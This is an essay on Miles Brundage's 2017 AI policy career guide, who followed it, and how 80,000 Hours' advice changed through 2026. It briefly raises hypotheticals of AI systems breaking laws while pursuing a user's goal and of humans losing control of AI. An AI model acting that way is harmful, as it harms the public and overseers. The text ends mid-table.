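# Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers and how its advice aged

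## What the 2017 guide advised

In June 2017 the charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. The guide was a long web article for people considering work on how society handles artificial intelligence (AI). 80,000 Hours was then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. AI was one of several problems 80,000 Hours recommended working on. The charity has concentrated on AI since 2025, especially the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all of what people can do.

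Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington before he moved to AI. In 2017 he was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University and working as a policy research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. FHI was small. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists about 24 people working there, including associates and support staff.

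The field was small when the guide appeared. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, a colleague of Brundage's, estimated that groups working on AI safety (keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) spent about $6.6 million in 2016. That was twice the 2015 figure, but budgets for AI strategy had grown by only about 20%. The only large strategy group he could find was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with its Strategic AI Research Centre. A team at Yale was forming, mostly on little or no pay. Farquhar suggested that somebody set up a pipeline for strategy and policy work, perhaps a master's course or a PhD programme. FHI presented the guide as a response to this shortage. Its staff wrote in the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) that Brundage's piece "aims to expand the pipeline of workers for AI strategy". The guide was therefore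 partly a recruiting document, and Brundage worked at one of the few places that could take recruits.

### Publication and later edits

Brundage's guide came out on 7 June 2017, a day after the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). In the episode, Wiblin, the charity's research director, asked Brundage about the guide and about points it left open. On 20 June the charity announced both to effective altruists in a forum post, *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* (2017).

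80,000 Hours has kept the guide online and continued to edit it, so the current text differs slightly from the one Brundage published. The dates of some references show that they were added later. The guide recommends the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Allan Dafoe founded in 2018, according to the centre. It also links to Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and a 2022 overview of the field. Two more linked items, a podcast with Dafoe and an article on US AI policy, date from May 2018 and January 2019, according to the 80,000 Hours topic archive. The note at the top that directs US citizens to that article gives it a longer title in one copy of the guide than in another, so 80,000 Hours has reworded the note too.

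Most of the rest of the guide reads as if it was written in 2017. Brundage remarks that OpenAI did not exist two years earlier, and he refers to a 2018 conference as upcoming. Wiblin's 2017 profile of the AI problem for 80,000 Hours, which American Security Today reprinted, also contains the guide's passages on government careers and the dangers of careless work in nearly the same words. At least one passage seems to have been cut, before or after publication, because an appendix refers to a UCLA fellowship as "mentioned above" but nothing above mentions it.

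### AI policy, near and far

Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other bodies also make such decisions. Under his definition, a laboratory's decision about whether to publish its code is AI policy. He used "AI strategy" to mean the study of the biggest questions, such as whether society should want AI to be widely or narrowly distributed and which research problems should come first.

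He then split the subject by time. Short-term AI policy covered issues society was already dealing with: liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias, automated surveillance, and the loss of some jobs. Long-term AI policy covered issues that would either arise only once AI was far more advanced or become much larger then, such as people being unable to control AI systems, or instability between states competing to build them. Brundage did not think this division was very firm. He wrote that the long-term issues might arise sooner than many people expected, and that the worst economic effects might come after the safety problems.

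Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. He gave no calculation for this figure, but much of his argument depended on it. He expected an additional person to achieve more in long-term work because it had higher stakes, fewer people and less developed ideas. Short-term work was still useful because it gave people experience, some of its frameworks might carry over to more powerful systems, and those doing it could be surer that their problem was real.

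Brundage gave three reasons to start working on AI policy in 2017, even though the systems in question might be decades away. Putting solutions into practice could take a long time. Some questions are easier to settle early, before people have fixed views and interests to defend. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so nobody could rule out a sudden advance. He added that bad policy could end in disaster even if engineers worked out how to control the systems.

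### The open questions

The guide then lists many research questions to give readers a sense of the work. On computer security, Brundage asked how likely AI was to find vulnerabilities cheaply and with more skill than people, and whether it would help defenders as soon as it helped attackers. He also asked whether governments should subsidise institutions that hold sensitive data if the two sides ended up competing for computing power. On autonomous weapons, he weighed possible gains (more precision, fewer civilian deaths) against a lower bar for entering combat and the risk of arms races. He asked what would happen if private citizens could get such weapons cheaply, and whether limits on development would only drive it underground or towards less responsible parties.

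Brundage asked how to safely deploy AI systems that have a very broad scope and can reason creatively over long periods. Such a system could do harm even while pursuing the goal its user gave it. For example, a system told to make money might break the law, which its developers may not foresee during testing. He asked whether developers could agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment, and which agreements anyone could enforce.

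In the podcast, Brundage said that making a system safer might also make it slower or weaker, which would give a company or country afraid of losing its lead a reason to skimp on safety. He said that asking it to act against its own interest would not work. He suggested instead that developers get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring, though he said this idea was not fully worked out. He told Wiblin that policy research was about where technical AI safety had been a few years earlier, with a fair idea of the problem but no concrete proposals yet.

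An appendix raises further questions, including how open AI research should be. Publishing research and code speeds up science and may keep power from concentrating, but it also helps people who would misuse AI and can feed a race. Another question is the loss of control over very powerful systems, with a "non-negligible chance" of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The appendix distinguishes this from a gradual loss of control without any dramatic event, in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue profit or other crude proxies for human goals, until they can no longer make meaningful collective choices about society's direction. Discriminatory algorithms and filter bubbles might be early cases. The last question is whether some AI systems could come to matter morally. If they did, employers could still copy them cheaply to create more AI "workers", and competition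 might push their pay down to the bare cost of running them.

### Research first, practice later

Brundage named four kinds of role: direct research, work inside government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment (connecting job seekers with employers and persuading people that the subject matters). He discussed only the first two at length. He ranked research above advocacy for the time being because there were so few good proposals to advocate. He thought advocacy might become critical later if a solution needed many parties to agree. He advised people with research experience to consider the open questions first. In the podcast he admitted to "a slight bias" towards direct work, and asked listeners to discount it because he wanted help with his own problems.

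Brundage thought practitioners, the people who carry out policies, needed stronger social skills and, above all, a senior position. The higher they stood in a government or a major AI company, the more say they would have as AI matured. He did not know which government bodies would matter most, since that depended on policies nobody had proposed yet. His long-term candidates included cabinets, the US National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, congressional committees, the European Commission, the United Nations and the leading companies. He valued jobs in local and state government mainly as experience, except in places like California, whose rules other governments might copy.

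Brundage wrote that it would "likely be years" before long-term policy practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical. People without clear credentials in long-term issues could therefore spend those years building career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that widen later options) and need not hold out for the best possible organisation at first. He advised them to stay opportunistic and move as power shifted. He told Wiblin that someone on a congressional committee that was losing its relevance to AI should think about leaving. At the time, the Trump administration had not yet nominated a director for the White House science office, and Brundage could not tell what the administration's agenda on AI would be.

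The forecast is hard to reconcile with his third reason for urgency. If nobody can rule out a sudden advance, readers cannot count on having the years it takes to reach a senior post. Brundage only partly addressed this by telling readers to apply for key roles as soon as they opened, provided they had a back-up plan. He thought some people would rise very quickly because so few were qualified.

He also warned that people could do more harm than good by mistake. Telling governments that machine intelligence will give them an edge over rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, makes an arms race more likely, and publishing weak or sensational analysis can discredit everyone else working on the problem. He advised caution and detailed discussion with experts. When Wiblin asked whether newcomers should therefore hold back, Brundage was more relaxed. He said that there would be Terminator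 pictures whatever anyone did and that staying out had downsides too, so people should build up their confidence gradually and stay modest about what they did not know.

### Where to work

For short-term research, Brundage suggested consulting firms, technology companies, several universities, and think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. He advised picking a post close to technical experts, with some freedom to set one's own research aims.

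The list for long-term research is short, and he called it "nearly comprehensive". In its present form it has eight entries:

- the Centre for the Governance of AI;
- two Cambridge centres, one for the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and one for the future of intelligence;
- DeepMind, the AI company that Google owns;
- Google Brain, Google's own deep learning project;
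- OpenAI;
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank;
- the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington;
- Harvard's Belfer Center.

FHI, where Brundage worked, is missing. Wiblin's 2017 profile named FHI and Dafoe's group at Yale among the key centres, so the Centre for the Governance of AI probably replaced them in the guide. The Washington think tank may also have been added later, because the profile listed it among groups working mainly on short-term issues.

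The guide recommends two of its entries only for certain jobs, namely roles in safety, ethics, policy and security at DeepMind, and the policy, safety and security teams at OpenAI. These conditions seem likely to have been added after 2017, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Wiblin's profile called both companies good places to work without any restriction, and the guide's own advice to practitioners still puts them "high on your list of desired jobs", also without one. Brundage was enthusiastic at the time about policy jobs, at least. When Wiblin asked which vacancy he most wished someone would fill, he picked a policy research job at DeepMind. He said people inside such companies did much the same work as academics but saw at first hand what the technology could do.

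He told readers to look beyond advertised jobs, ask about posts that might open later and, as he put it in the podcast, work in adjacent areas if they could not get into exactly the right place.

### How to get in

Brundage wanted people who knew a little about many disciplines and a lot about at least one. He discussed AI, political science, law, economics, philosophy, several other social sciences and security studies, and singled out security experts as too rare in the field. He suggested that undergraduates consider a double major in computer science and one of political science, public policy or economics.

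Brundage's rule of thumb for keeping up with the technology was to read about three AI papers a week. The goal was "interactional expertise", which he explained as being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference without being able to write a new research paper. Beginners could start with an online course and Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*. He was less strict with Wiblin, telling him that no particular level of technical knowledge was necessary to contribute something. For instance, a person could read up on surveillance and coercion to study how authoritarian states might use AI.

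Brundage gave networking as much weight as study because much of the best thinking was unpublished, some of it in internal Google Docs, and newcomers could reach it only through the people who had written it. He therefore recommended AI conferences, Facebook groups and internships. He also held that nobody learns policy-making from books, because people discover whom to approach and what is politically possible by working in or near a government or a company. For Americans he listed fellowships, including one from the American Association for the Advancement of Science that places scientists in Congress and federal agencies. For Britons he suggested working for a member of parliament or joining the civil service. He was most enthusiastic about AI researchers moving into policy, since few people in policy had a strong technical background.

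Brundage's reading list also served as a test of fit for AI policy work. He wrote that finding all of it boring was a bad sign, and that spotting gaps one could fill was a very good one.

Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered a more demanding test in an appendix. He thought the field was so undeveloped that a smart, very self-directed person could plausibly make progress alone, and that it was reasonable to spend 50 to 500 hours, or up to about three months of full-time work, finding out. He suggested applying for a grant to cover this time and talking to as many people who thought deeply about the subject as possible. He most hoped to see a paper that either gave a helpful overview of one of his priority questions or explained a piece of one especially well. His priorities were the deployment problem; realistic scenarios for how transformative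 AI might arrive and how each party could respond; and milestones for tracking progress towards it, with probabilities attached. When 80,000 Hours asked him for three people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he named only Allan Dafoe.

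## Who followed the guide

Nobody kept a count of the people who took Brundage's advice. The best direct evidence is 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), whose figures run to the end of November, including the guide's first six months. It describes five people who had shifted their plans substantially towards AI policy or strategy.

Two of them already worked in government. After reading the charity's material and speaking with its staff, they planned to focus more on AI safety. The charity gave the AI policy guide as an example of what they had read. The other three were at top universities. They had switched their focus to AI policy or strategy and were already working with leading people in the field, such as Dafoe. Two of these three had decided to do PhDs, in law and political science, so they could achieve more later.

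These choices fit the guide's advice quite well. Brundage wanted people with deep knowledge of at least one discipline, his list included law and political science, and Dafoe was the only doctoral supervisor Beckstead could name. But the field was so small in 2017 that a newcomer would probably have come across Dafoe anyway. The charity mentioned the guide only in connection with the two government employees, and it reported only what they intended to do.

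### How large the changes were

80,000 Hours counted a "plan change" when someone reported that they had switched career plans because of the charity and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on its size and likely impact. Switching to a different graduate programme might be rated 1 or 0.1. A 10 usually meant the person had entered a priority path (a type of career the charity especially recommends) or something it thought equally useful.

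In the year to November 2017 the charity recorded 1,410 plan changes. It rated 728 of them 0.1, 632 of them 1, and 50 of them 10, compared with 19 rated 10 the year before. The five AI policy cases appear to be among the 50, which would make them a tenth of that group. Technical AI safety drew more people. The charity knew of over 15 graduate students who were aiming for safety research because of its work. Nine of the year's large changes were moves to effective altruist organisations.

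At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours added ratings of 100 and 1,000 because it had come to think its best cases were worth far more than the rest. An appendix to its next review (80,000 Hours, 2019) gave becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI as an example of a 100. A rating of 10 often went to someone with roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting that far, or to someone who might well have made the change anyway. On that scale, the five AI policy cases together were worth about half as much as one successful AI strategy researcher.

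The charity estimated that only 40% of the 50 had started to have an impact, compared with 72% in 2016. Another 30% had passed a milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme, but were still building career capital, and the remaining 30% had not yet passed one. The charity attributed the fall to the growing number of people heading into research, which takes years of study.

### From visitor to career change

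80,000 Hours also published figures for September 2017, a typical month, on how many people moved from one stage to the next. The figures cover the whole site and every cause it recommended, not just the guide.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | 162,640 |
| Visitors who spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review | 3,042 |
| Applications for coaching | 225 |
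| Applicants the charity most wanted to coach | 43 |
| People who received coaching | 41 |
| Changes rated 10 that the charity expected within six months | 4.1 |
| Changes rated 10 that it expected within 18 months | 8 |

That is about one large change within six months for every 40,000 visitors, or for every 740 people who read something carefully. It isn't clear whether the 3,042 include readers of the guide, which was neither a problem profile nor an ordinary career review. If its readers behaved like the others, several hundred people would have had to read it carefully to produce one large change within six months.

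The coaching figures look much better, at one large change for every ten people, but the charity coached only roughly the top fifth of applicants. It chose those it thought it could help most and who had the best chance of entering a priority path. It used its articles partly to find such people. An appeal at the end of its AI problem profile, which had about 3,000 readers a month, brought in one or two very good candidates each month. Over the year, such online appeals brought in 132 of the 274 applicants in the top group, and effective altruism conferences brought in another 62.

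### Would they have done it anyway?

The guide is unlikely to have caused the five changes by itself, because it came out in June and the count closed in November. On average, about two years passed between someone's first use of the site and a change rated 10, so people who reported one in 2017 had typically started reading in 2015. The guide could have persuaded someone who was already thinking about AI policy, but it can hardly have taken many people from knowing nothing about the field to a new career in five months.

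The guide's influence is also hard to separate from that of the conversations that went with it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours thought that large changes basically required some contact in person and that online material alone "isn't sufficient". But when it asked 42 people with changes rated 10 in 2017 what had mattered most, 16 chose its online research and 14 chose one-on-one advice. In 2018, 21 out of 39 chose the research. Of the 13 people with changes rated 100 over both years, only two put reading first, while five chose advice and four chose talking to someone in the community. The numbers are small, but articles seem to have been better at getting people to change direction than at getting them into the most valuable jobs.

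The 2017 review also noted that 80,000 Hours may mostly have sped up career changes that would have happened anyway. Many of its readers were already involved in effective altruism, and might later have been persuaded by someone else there or reached the same conclusion alone. The charity estimated that its 100 biggest career changes to date added 3,000 years of work if each lasted for a 30-year career, but only 200 if each person had started two years sooner. For the five AI policy cases, the same calculation gives 150 years or 10. The charity thought two years was a conservative guess, but it published nothing about the five cases that would show which figure is closer.

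Later checks on the charity's method give some reason to prefer a low figure. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without the charity. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When staff reviewed their top cases, five they had rated 100 or more failed a stricter standard. The charity concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easily it could change careers, especially for people who already had ties to effective altruism. The five AI policy cases come from an earlier version of the same system and rely on the same kind of self-report,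 so they should be discounted at least as much.

### People with names

The 2017 review gave no names for its AI policy cases, but 80,000 Hours (2019) named some people in its review of 2018. The clearest case is Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law student who was already interested in effective altruism but planned to earn money in corporate law and give it away, or to work on environmental or prison law. After O'Keefe applied for advice in 2017, Peter McIntyre, one of the charity's coaches, suggested AI policy and introduced O'Keefe to people working on it. O'Keefe then interned at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which went on to offer O'Keefe a job. O'Keefe put the chance of being on this path without the charity at under 5%, though staff thought that was probably too low.

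Cullen O'Keefe has stayed in the field since the move. In a forum post, O'Keefe dated the internship to the summer of 2018 and reported having since joined OpenAI's policy team as a research scientist. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, now lists O'Keefe on its website as managing director of research. One of the three unnamed people at top universities could be O'Keefe, but the charity's account of O'Keefe's change of plan centres on a conversation with a coach and does not mention the guide.

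Reading played a larger part in Carina Prunkl's career change, according to 80,000 Hours. She had a doctorate from Oxford in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and meant to stay in academic philosophy of physics. The charity reported that its research made her aware of how important AI governance was and led her to apply for advice. Its advisers pointed her to a programme for research scholars at FHI, where she went on to work on the ethics and governance of AI. One would expect a reader of the guide to take this route, since Brundage was recruiting for this kind of research. But 80,000 Hours credited its research in general and did not say which articles she had read.

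Michael Page, a former lawyer, became a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The article that made him leave law was about talent shortages, not AI. He estimated that the charity had brought him into direct work two years early, the speed-up its staff had worried about.

A brief search found nobody who publicly credits the guide or Wiblin's podcast episode with Brundage. That is weak evidence, because few people write down which article changed their minds. In *Fireside Chat*, a public conversation about AI governance, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung described how they got into the field. Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, had become interested in effective altruism when Dafoe was looking for researchers, and he took the opportunity. He dated his start to about 2016, before the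 guide existed. Anderljung had been a management consultant and had run Effective Altruism Sweden. He then applied to several organisations that might need someone for operations and recruitment, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both got in through the effective altruism community and a suitable vacancy, and neither mentioned the guide.

Garfinkel also thought that at least a few dozen people should be working on the long-term implications of AI, and that the actual number was close to that. Even two or three more people would have noticeably enlarged a field of that size.

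### Signs of wider influence

The charity itself took AI policy more seriously after 2017. That year it drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, and the roles it added included AI safety policy and AI safety strategy. Little of this was due to the guide, because the charity based the list on a survey of community leaders and its own analysis of what its top problems most needed. It did cite the guide as the published result of its work on how people get into AI policy.

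Late in 2017, 80,000 Hours also hired Niel Bowerman as a full-time AI policy specialist to find the most pressing gaps in the field and get people to fill them. He had been on its staff in 2013 and had then been assistant director of FHI. By then, 80,000 Hours believed that promoting AI policy and strategy as careers had "helped to cause a significant shift in where people focus" within effective altruism, but it gave no figures. If it was right, the guide probably contributed, as the charity's main article on the subject, along with its podcasts and coaching.

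In the same review, the charity also worried that its online material might encourage unqualified people to enter AI policy and do damage, much as Brundage had warned. It later decided that between about 2017 and 2019 it had given too strong an impression of caring only about AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, highly engaged members of the community overestimated how much the charity's staff valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, by a factor of two to five.

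The 2018 review's written figures on AI policy cover Bowerman's work. He advised 46 people and surveyed 134 about what was keeping them out of the field. Some lacked credentials or money, but the main obstacle was that they knew too little about the specific options open to them. This reflects rather poorly on the guide, which had been online for some time with its lists of employers and fellowships. Either many of these people had not read it or it was not concrete enough for them. 80,000 Hours later called the survey "only moderately useful", so the result may not deserve much weight. Bowerman then wrote his own article for Americans, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019).

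After the newer article came out, 80,000 Hours still recommended the guide as "somewhat out of date, but still valuable" in its *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, which includes a US commission's report from 2021. The list gives items up to three stars for priority. The guide and the podcast with Brundage each have one, while Bowerman's article has three. Bowerman seems to have compiled the list, since it gives his work address for suggestions, so the recommendation comes from the guide's own publisher. It suggests that the charity's specialist still thought the guide worth reading about four years after it came out, but only after many other items.

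## Research before government work: how 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Brundage put research ahead of government work for the time being because there were so few good policies to carry out. Three months later his colleague Carrick Flynn, who had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, made a much stronger version of the same argument. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) argued that a few very hard research questions were holding up nearly everything else in the field, so most people who wanted to help would have to wait.

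### Waiting for a strategy

Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for work on questions in a field where researchers have not yet settled the basic concepts and methods. Ben Garfinkel gave him an example for the post, which was to ask how advanced AI might plausibly arrive and how policy should differ in each case. It might come through steady improvement, as industrial technology did, or in a sudden jump, or in some way that resembles neither. Garfinkel wanted a good list of such scenarios so that researchers could say, for example, that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third. He thought AI strategy did not yet have such a list.

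Flynn believed very few people could do this work. He had tried and failed, and the only good sign of talent he knew was having done it before. But he thought even a little progress would help a lot. Once somebody had untangled the big questions, other researchers would have problems they could study. Their answers would lead to a strategy and then to concrete recommendations, which people in government could carry out. Until then, he wrote, implementation was "mostly stalled".

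Flynn opposed acting on best guesses in the meantime because policies are hard to reverse. Legislators rarely pass a law and then its opposite, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He did not know whether the United States should want a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He was confident in only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint government research projects based in neutral countries. Brundage, who commented on a draft, replied that large new projects might leak information and make the issue more political. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections, though he saw drawbacks to that too.

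Flynn told people to build up their skills and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, because there might be little time to act when the need came. He recommended Brundage's guide for working out how to prepare. So both men encouraged people to enter government but advised against pushing for detailed policies once there.

Some readers objected at once in the comments. One, who reported having an inside view of Washington, expected AI to become a busy policy area soon regardless of what the strategists did. China had just published a national plan, and American think tanks were hiring. The commenter argued that if careful people held back, less careful ones would write the policies and gain the influence that comes with being early. Another commenter doubted that theory should come first. They argued that ten clever outsiders theorising about the medical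 establishment would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes, and that the same might be true of governments and AI companies. On this view, researchers need people with government experience before they can work out a strategy, which is the reverse of Flynn's order.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed" with no reason given, so it is unclear whether Flynn dropped his diagnosis, his advice or both.

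### The 2019 case for government

80,000 Hours published Bowerman's article on US government careers in January 2019, according to its topic archive. Its announcement said he had talked to senior officials, other federal employees, congressional staff and AI researchers. Bowerman argued that the government would probably have a large part in how advanced AI was developed and used, and that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in this area. The announcement described jobs that "may one day" let these people work on the most relevant issues. So Bowerman also expected people to wait before they could do that work, but he treated government as a main career destination in its own right.

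80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) is still online in a version revised in July 2023. Its summary no longer includes the words "one day". The charity estimates that at least 20 senior officials should know the subject well, so about 200 people would need to start on this path if one in ten reaches a senior post. It also warns that the typical person on this path will probably have little effect, because they need to be in the right place when an important decision comes up. For readers who have the choice, it prefers a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington.

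One finding from the interviews weakens Flynn's case for waiting. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they rarely made remarkably good things happen and more often stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. An official can stop a harmful policy without a complete strategy for AI, but still needs to know enough to recognise one.

80,000 Hours illustrated how much influence an official might have by dividing the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels. The article's text puts this budget at $1.2 trillion, but the figures in its table imply about $1.7 trillion. According to a footnote, the budget had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, so the charity seems to have updated the table but not the text. The last column below repeats the calculation with $1.2 trillion.

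| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person in the article | Budget per person from $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

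The Senior Executive Service is the layer of officials just below the political appointees. The charity calls its method "more of an upper bound" because each row divides the same money. If 4,000 appointees controlled $425 million each, nothing would be left for anyone else. In practice, superiors limit what each person can do, and managers hand part of their budgets to their teams.

The charity also guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff. The method can't understate the influence of appointees on average, because it already credits them with the whole budget, but it could do so for a few people at the very top. The estimate is useful mainly for showing that senior officials may influence very large sums of money. It leaves out powers that require little spending, such as negotiating an agreement between countries.

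### From ideas to implementation

The next replacement was a career review covering the whole field, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), which 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021. It is probably the untitled career review on the subject that the charity's archive lists under October 2021. Some of the wording looks older. For example, it describes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began its AI policy work in 2019, as a new think tank.

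The review gave research and implementation equal prominence, but Flynn's influence on it is clear. It linked to his post and repeated that the field needed disentanglement research. It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning rather than pushing for a specific proposal. There were still very few research jobs, and the advice to people who could not get one had changed. They could keep building expertise until the field grew, or turn to policy jobs, which could take in hundreds of people.

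80,000 Hours first published its next review in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate. In a condensed version for the forum, it divided the work into six categories: government, research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. It did not expect openings in all of them yet. Auditing was especially new, and 80,000 Hours gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous abilities before their release.

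In 2023 the charity still saw a shortage of ideas, but a more practical one than Flynn had described. Few concrete proposals were ready for governments to adopt, and several experts warned that much research on AI governance might prove useless. Jade Leung had pointed to this gap six years earlier in a comment on Flynn's draft. Flynn's scheme went from grand strategy to implementation and left out the work in between of comparing possible policy tools and finding one that would work.

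In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its list of career paths, ahead of technical safety research. Its reasons, given in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, included that there were many more jobs, governments seemed readier to act, and companies had begun to resist rules meant to reduce risk. The charity wrote that work on AI governance had once "largely meant researching nascent ideas" but no longer did. The new ranking did not put officials above researchers, since AI governance includes both.

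80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, assumed that readers might want to work in American policy and helped them choose where. It covered the White House, federal departments, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It advised readers to consider which of these had legal powers, such as control over chip exports, and which could influence those that did.

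Much of the guide's advice was about timing. A crisis can make new laws possible, and people who start preparing only then may be too late. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For readers who expected the most important AI decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggested fellowships, jobs in Congress and short master's courses over longer law degrees or doctorates.

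80,000 Hours moved furthest from the 2017 position in 2026, when it wrote in *AI policy in the US government* that implementation is "often a bigger bottleneck" than good ideas. By implementation it meant getting the details right, writing language that holds up, and dealing with the politics between agencies. It offered no measurements, and its main example does not fit very well. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mostly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl drove the increase. That looks at least as much like a policy aimed at the wrong target as a good idea badly carried out. The charity still recommends policy research as a career, and it warns that its advice on particular agencies and jobs will age quickly.

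### The timing forecast

Brundage forecast that policy practice would not become critical for years. This was hard to get wrong, since he did not say how many years or what would count as critical. 80,000 Hours traced the new interest in regulating AI to late 2022 and 2023. Its 2024 update listed export controls on AI hardware, international summits, President Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act as a surprising amount of action in a short time. The United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022, Biden signed the order a year later, and the European act came into force in August 2024. Practice therefore became pressing roughly five to seven years after the guide, so the forecast was right.

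The shortage also moved in the order Flynn expected, from strategy to concrete proposals to implementation, but his chain of events is a poor explanation of what happened. Governments acted before researchers had settled the strategic questions. They did so because AI had become much more capable and the public had noticed, as the commenter with the inside view of Washington had more or less predicted.

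Even if the forecast was correct, readers who remembered only that research came first could have entered government too late. Somebody who wanted a senior post by 2023 needed to enter well before then, when practical policy work did not yet seem urgent. Brundage deserves credit for telling researchers as well as future officials to get at least some experience of that work, and for recommending internships in Congress, the White House and federal agencies. A reader who followed this advice in 2017 would have had about five years to learn how government works.

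80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recounts that CSET researchers were studying export controls on AI in 2019, when few policymakers cared about the subject, and later testified to Congress on it. This supports Brundage's view that research was valuable early on. It also counts against Flynn's stricter view, because the researchers worked on a concrete policy long before there was an agreed strategy.

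### State governments

Brundage valued state jobs mainly as experience, except in places like California, and his advice about those places has held up better than his advice about states in general. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish plans for limiting catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers at their companies. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires developers to disclose more. 80,000 Hours noted that large companies often treat a major state's rules as a national standard. Brundage had similarly expected other governments to copy California.

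The charity now recommends state work for its direct effects as well. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours named California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the states where jobs tend to matter most. It wrote that states move much faster than the federal government and that their jobs are less competitive. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board likewise described a fellowship advising California's technology department on advanced AI as a route to "direct high impact" as well as a way to build skills.

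Brundage's caution still has some merit. 80,000 Hours thinks federal work usually has greater potential and describes state jobs as a good starting point for federal ones. The federal government could also undo much of what the states have done. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and in December an executive order set out to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Congress could override state AI rules that someone had spent years on, though that person would keep the experience, which is what Brundage valued.

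### Doing harm by mistake

Brundage's warnings about harm, such as encouraging an arms race or discrediting the field, were mostly about what people say. In 2026, 80,000 Hours worried more about what people do once they have power. They might tie AI safety to one political camp, which would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. They might also give the false impression that someone has the risks under control, or hold back very beneficial technology. 80,000 Hours rates the danger of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance work, partly because a bad law is much harder to undo than a bad think tank report.

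Brundage advised people to be cautious and consult experts. 80,000 Hours adds that they should rule out actions that might have a big negative effect, get training, and take on only projects that match their abilities. Its advice on the Defense Department shows how hard this is to apply. In the 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours counted the department among the especially promising places to work, but in the 2026 review it saw significant potential for harm there and noted that it had recommended few of the department's jobs. Both assessments could be true, since the power that makes a post useful also makes it dangerous, but a reader choosing a job would get rather different advice from the two articles.

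## Employers, skills and openings: how the practical advice aged

By April 2024 Brundage was giving people advice on AI policy careers several times a week, so he published his usual answers. In them, Brundage (2024) called his "old career advice doc" "basically obsolete". He did not give its title, but he most likely meant the 2017 guide.

His reason was that the field kept changing. Anthropic was only a few years old, many nonprofits and startups were only a few months old, and OpenAI had not existed when he started out. Until very recently, governments had offered far fewer jobs specific to AI policy. These changes are a good reason to distrust the guide's lists of employers, but they matter less for its advice about skills, some of which he repeated in 2024.

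### Employers

In its current review of policy research careers, 80,000 Hours names 14 organisations besides the AI companies. The table shows which of them the guide also recommended as places to do research.

| Type | Organisations in the current review | Also in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | CSET, RAND, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | RAND, for short-term research |
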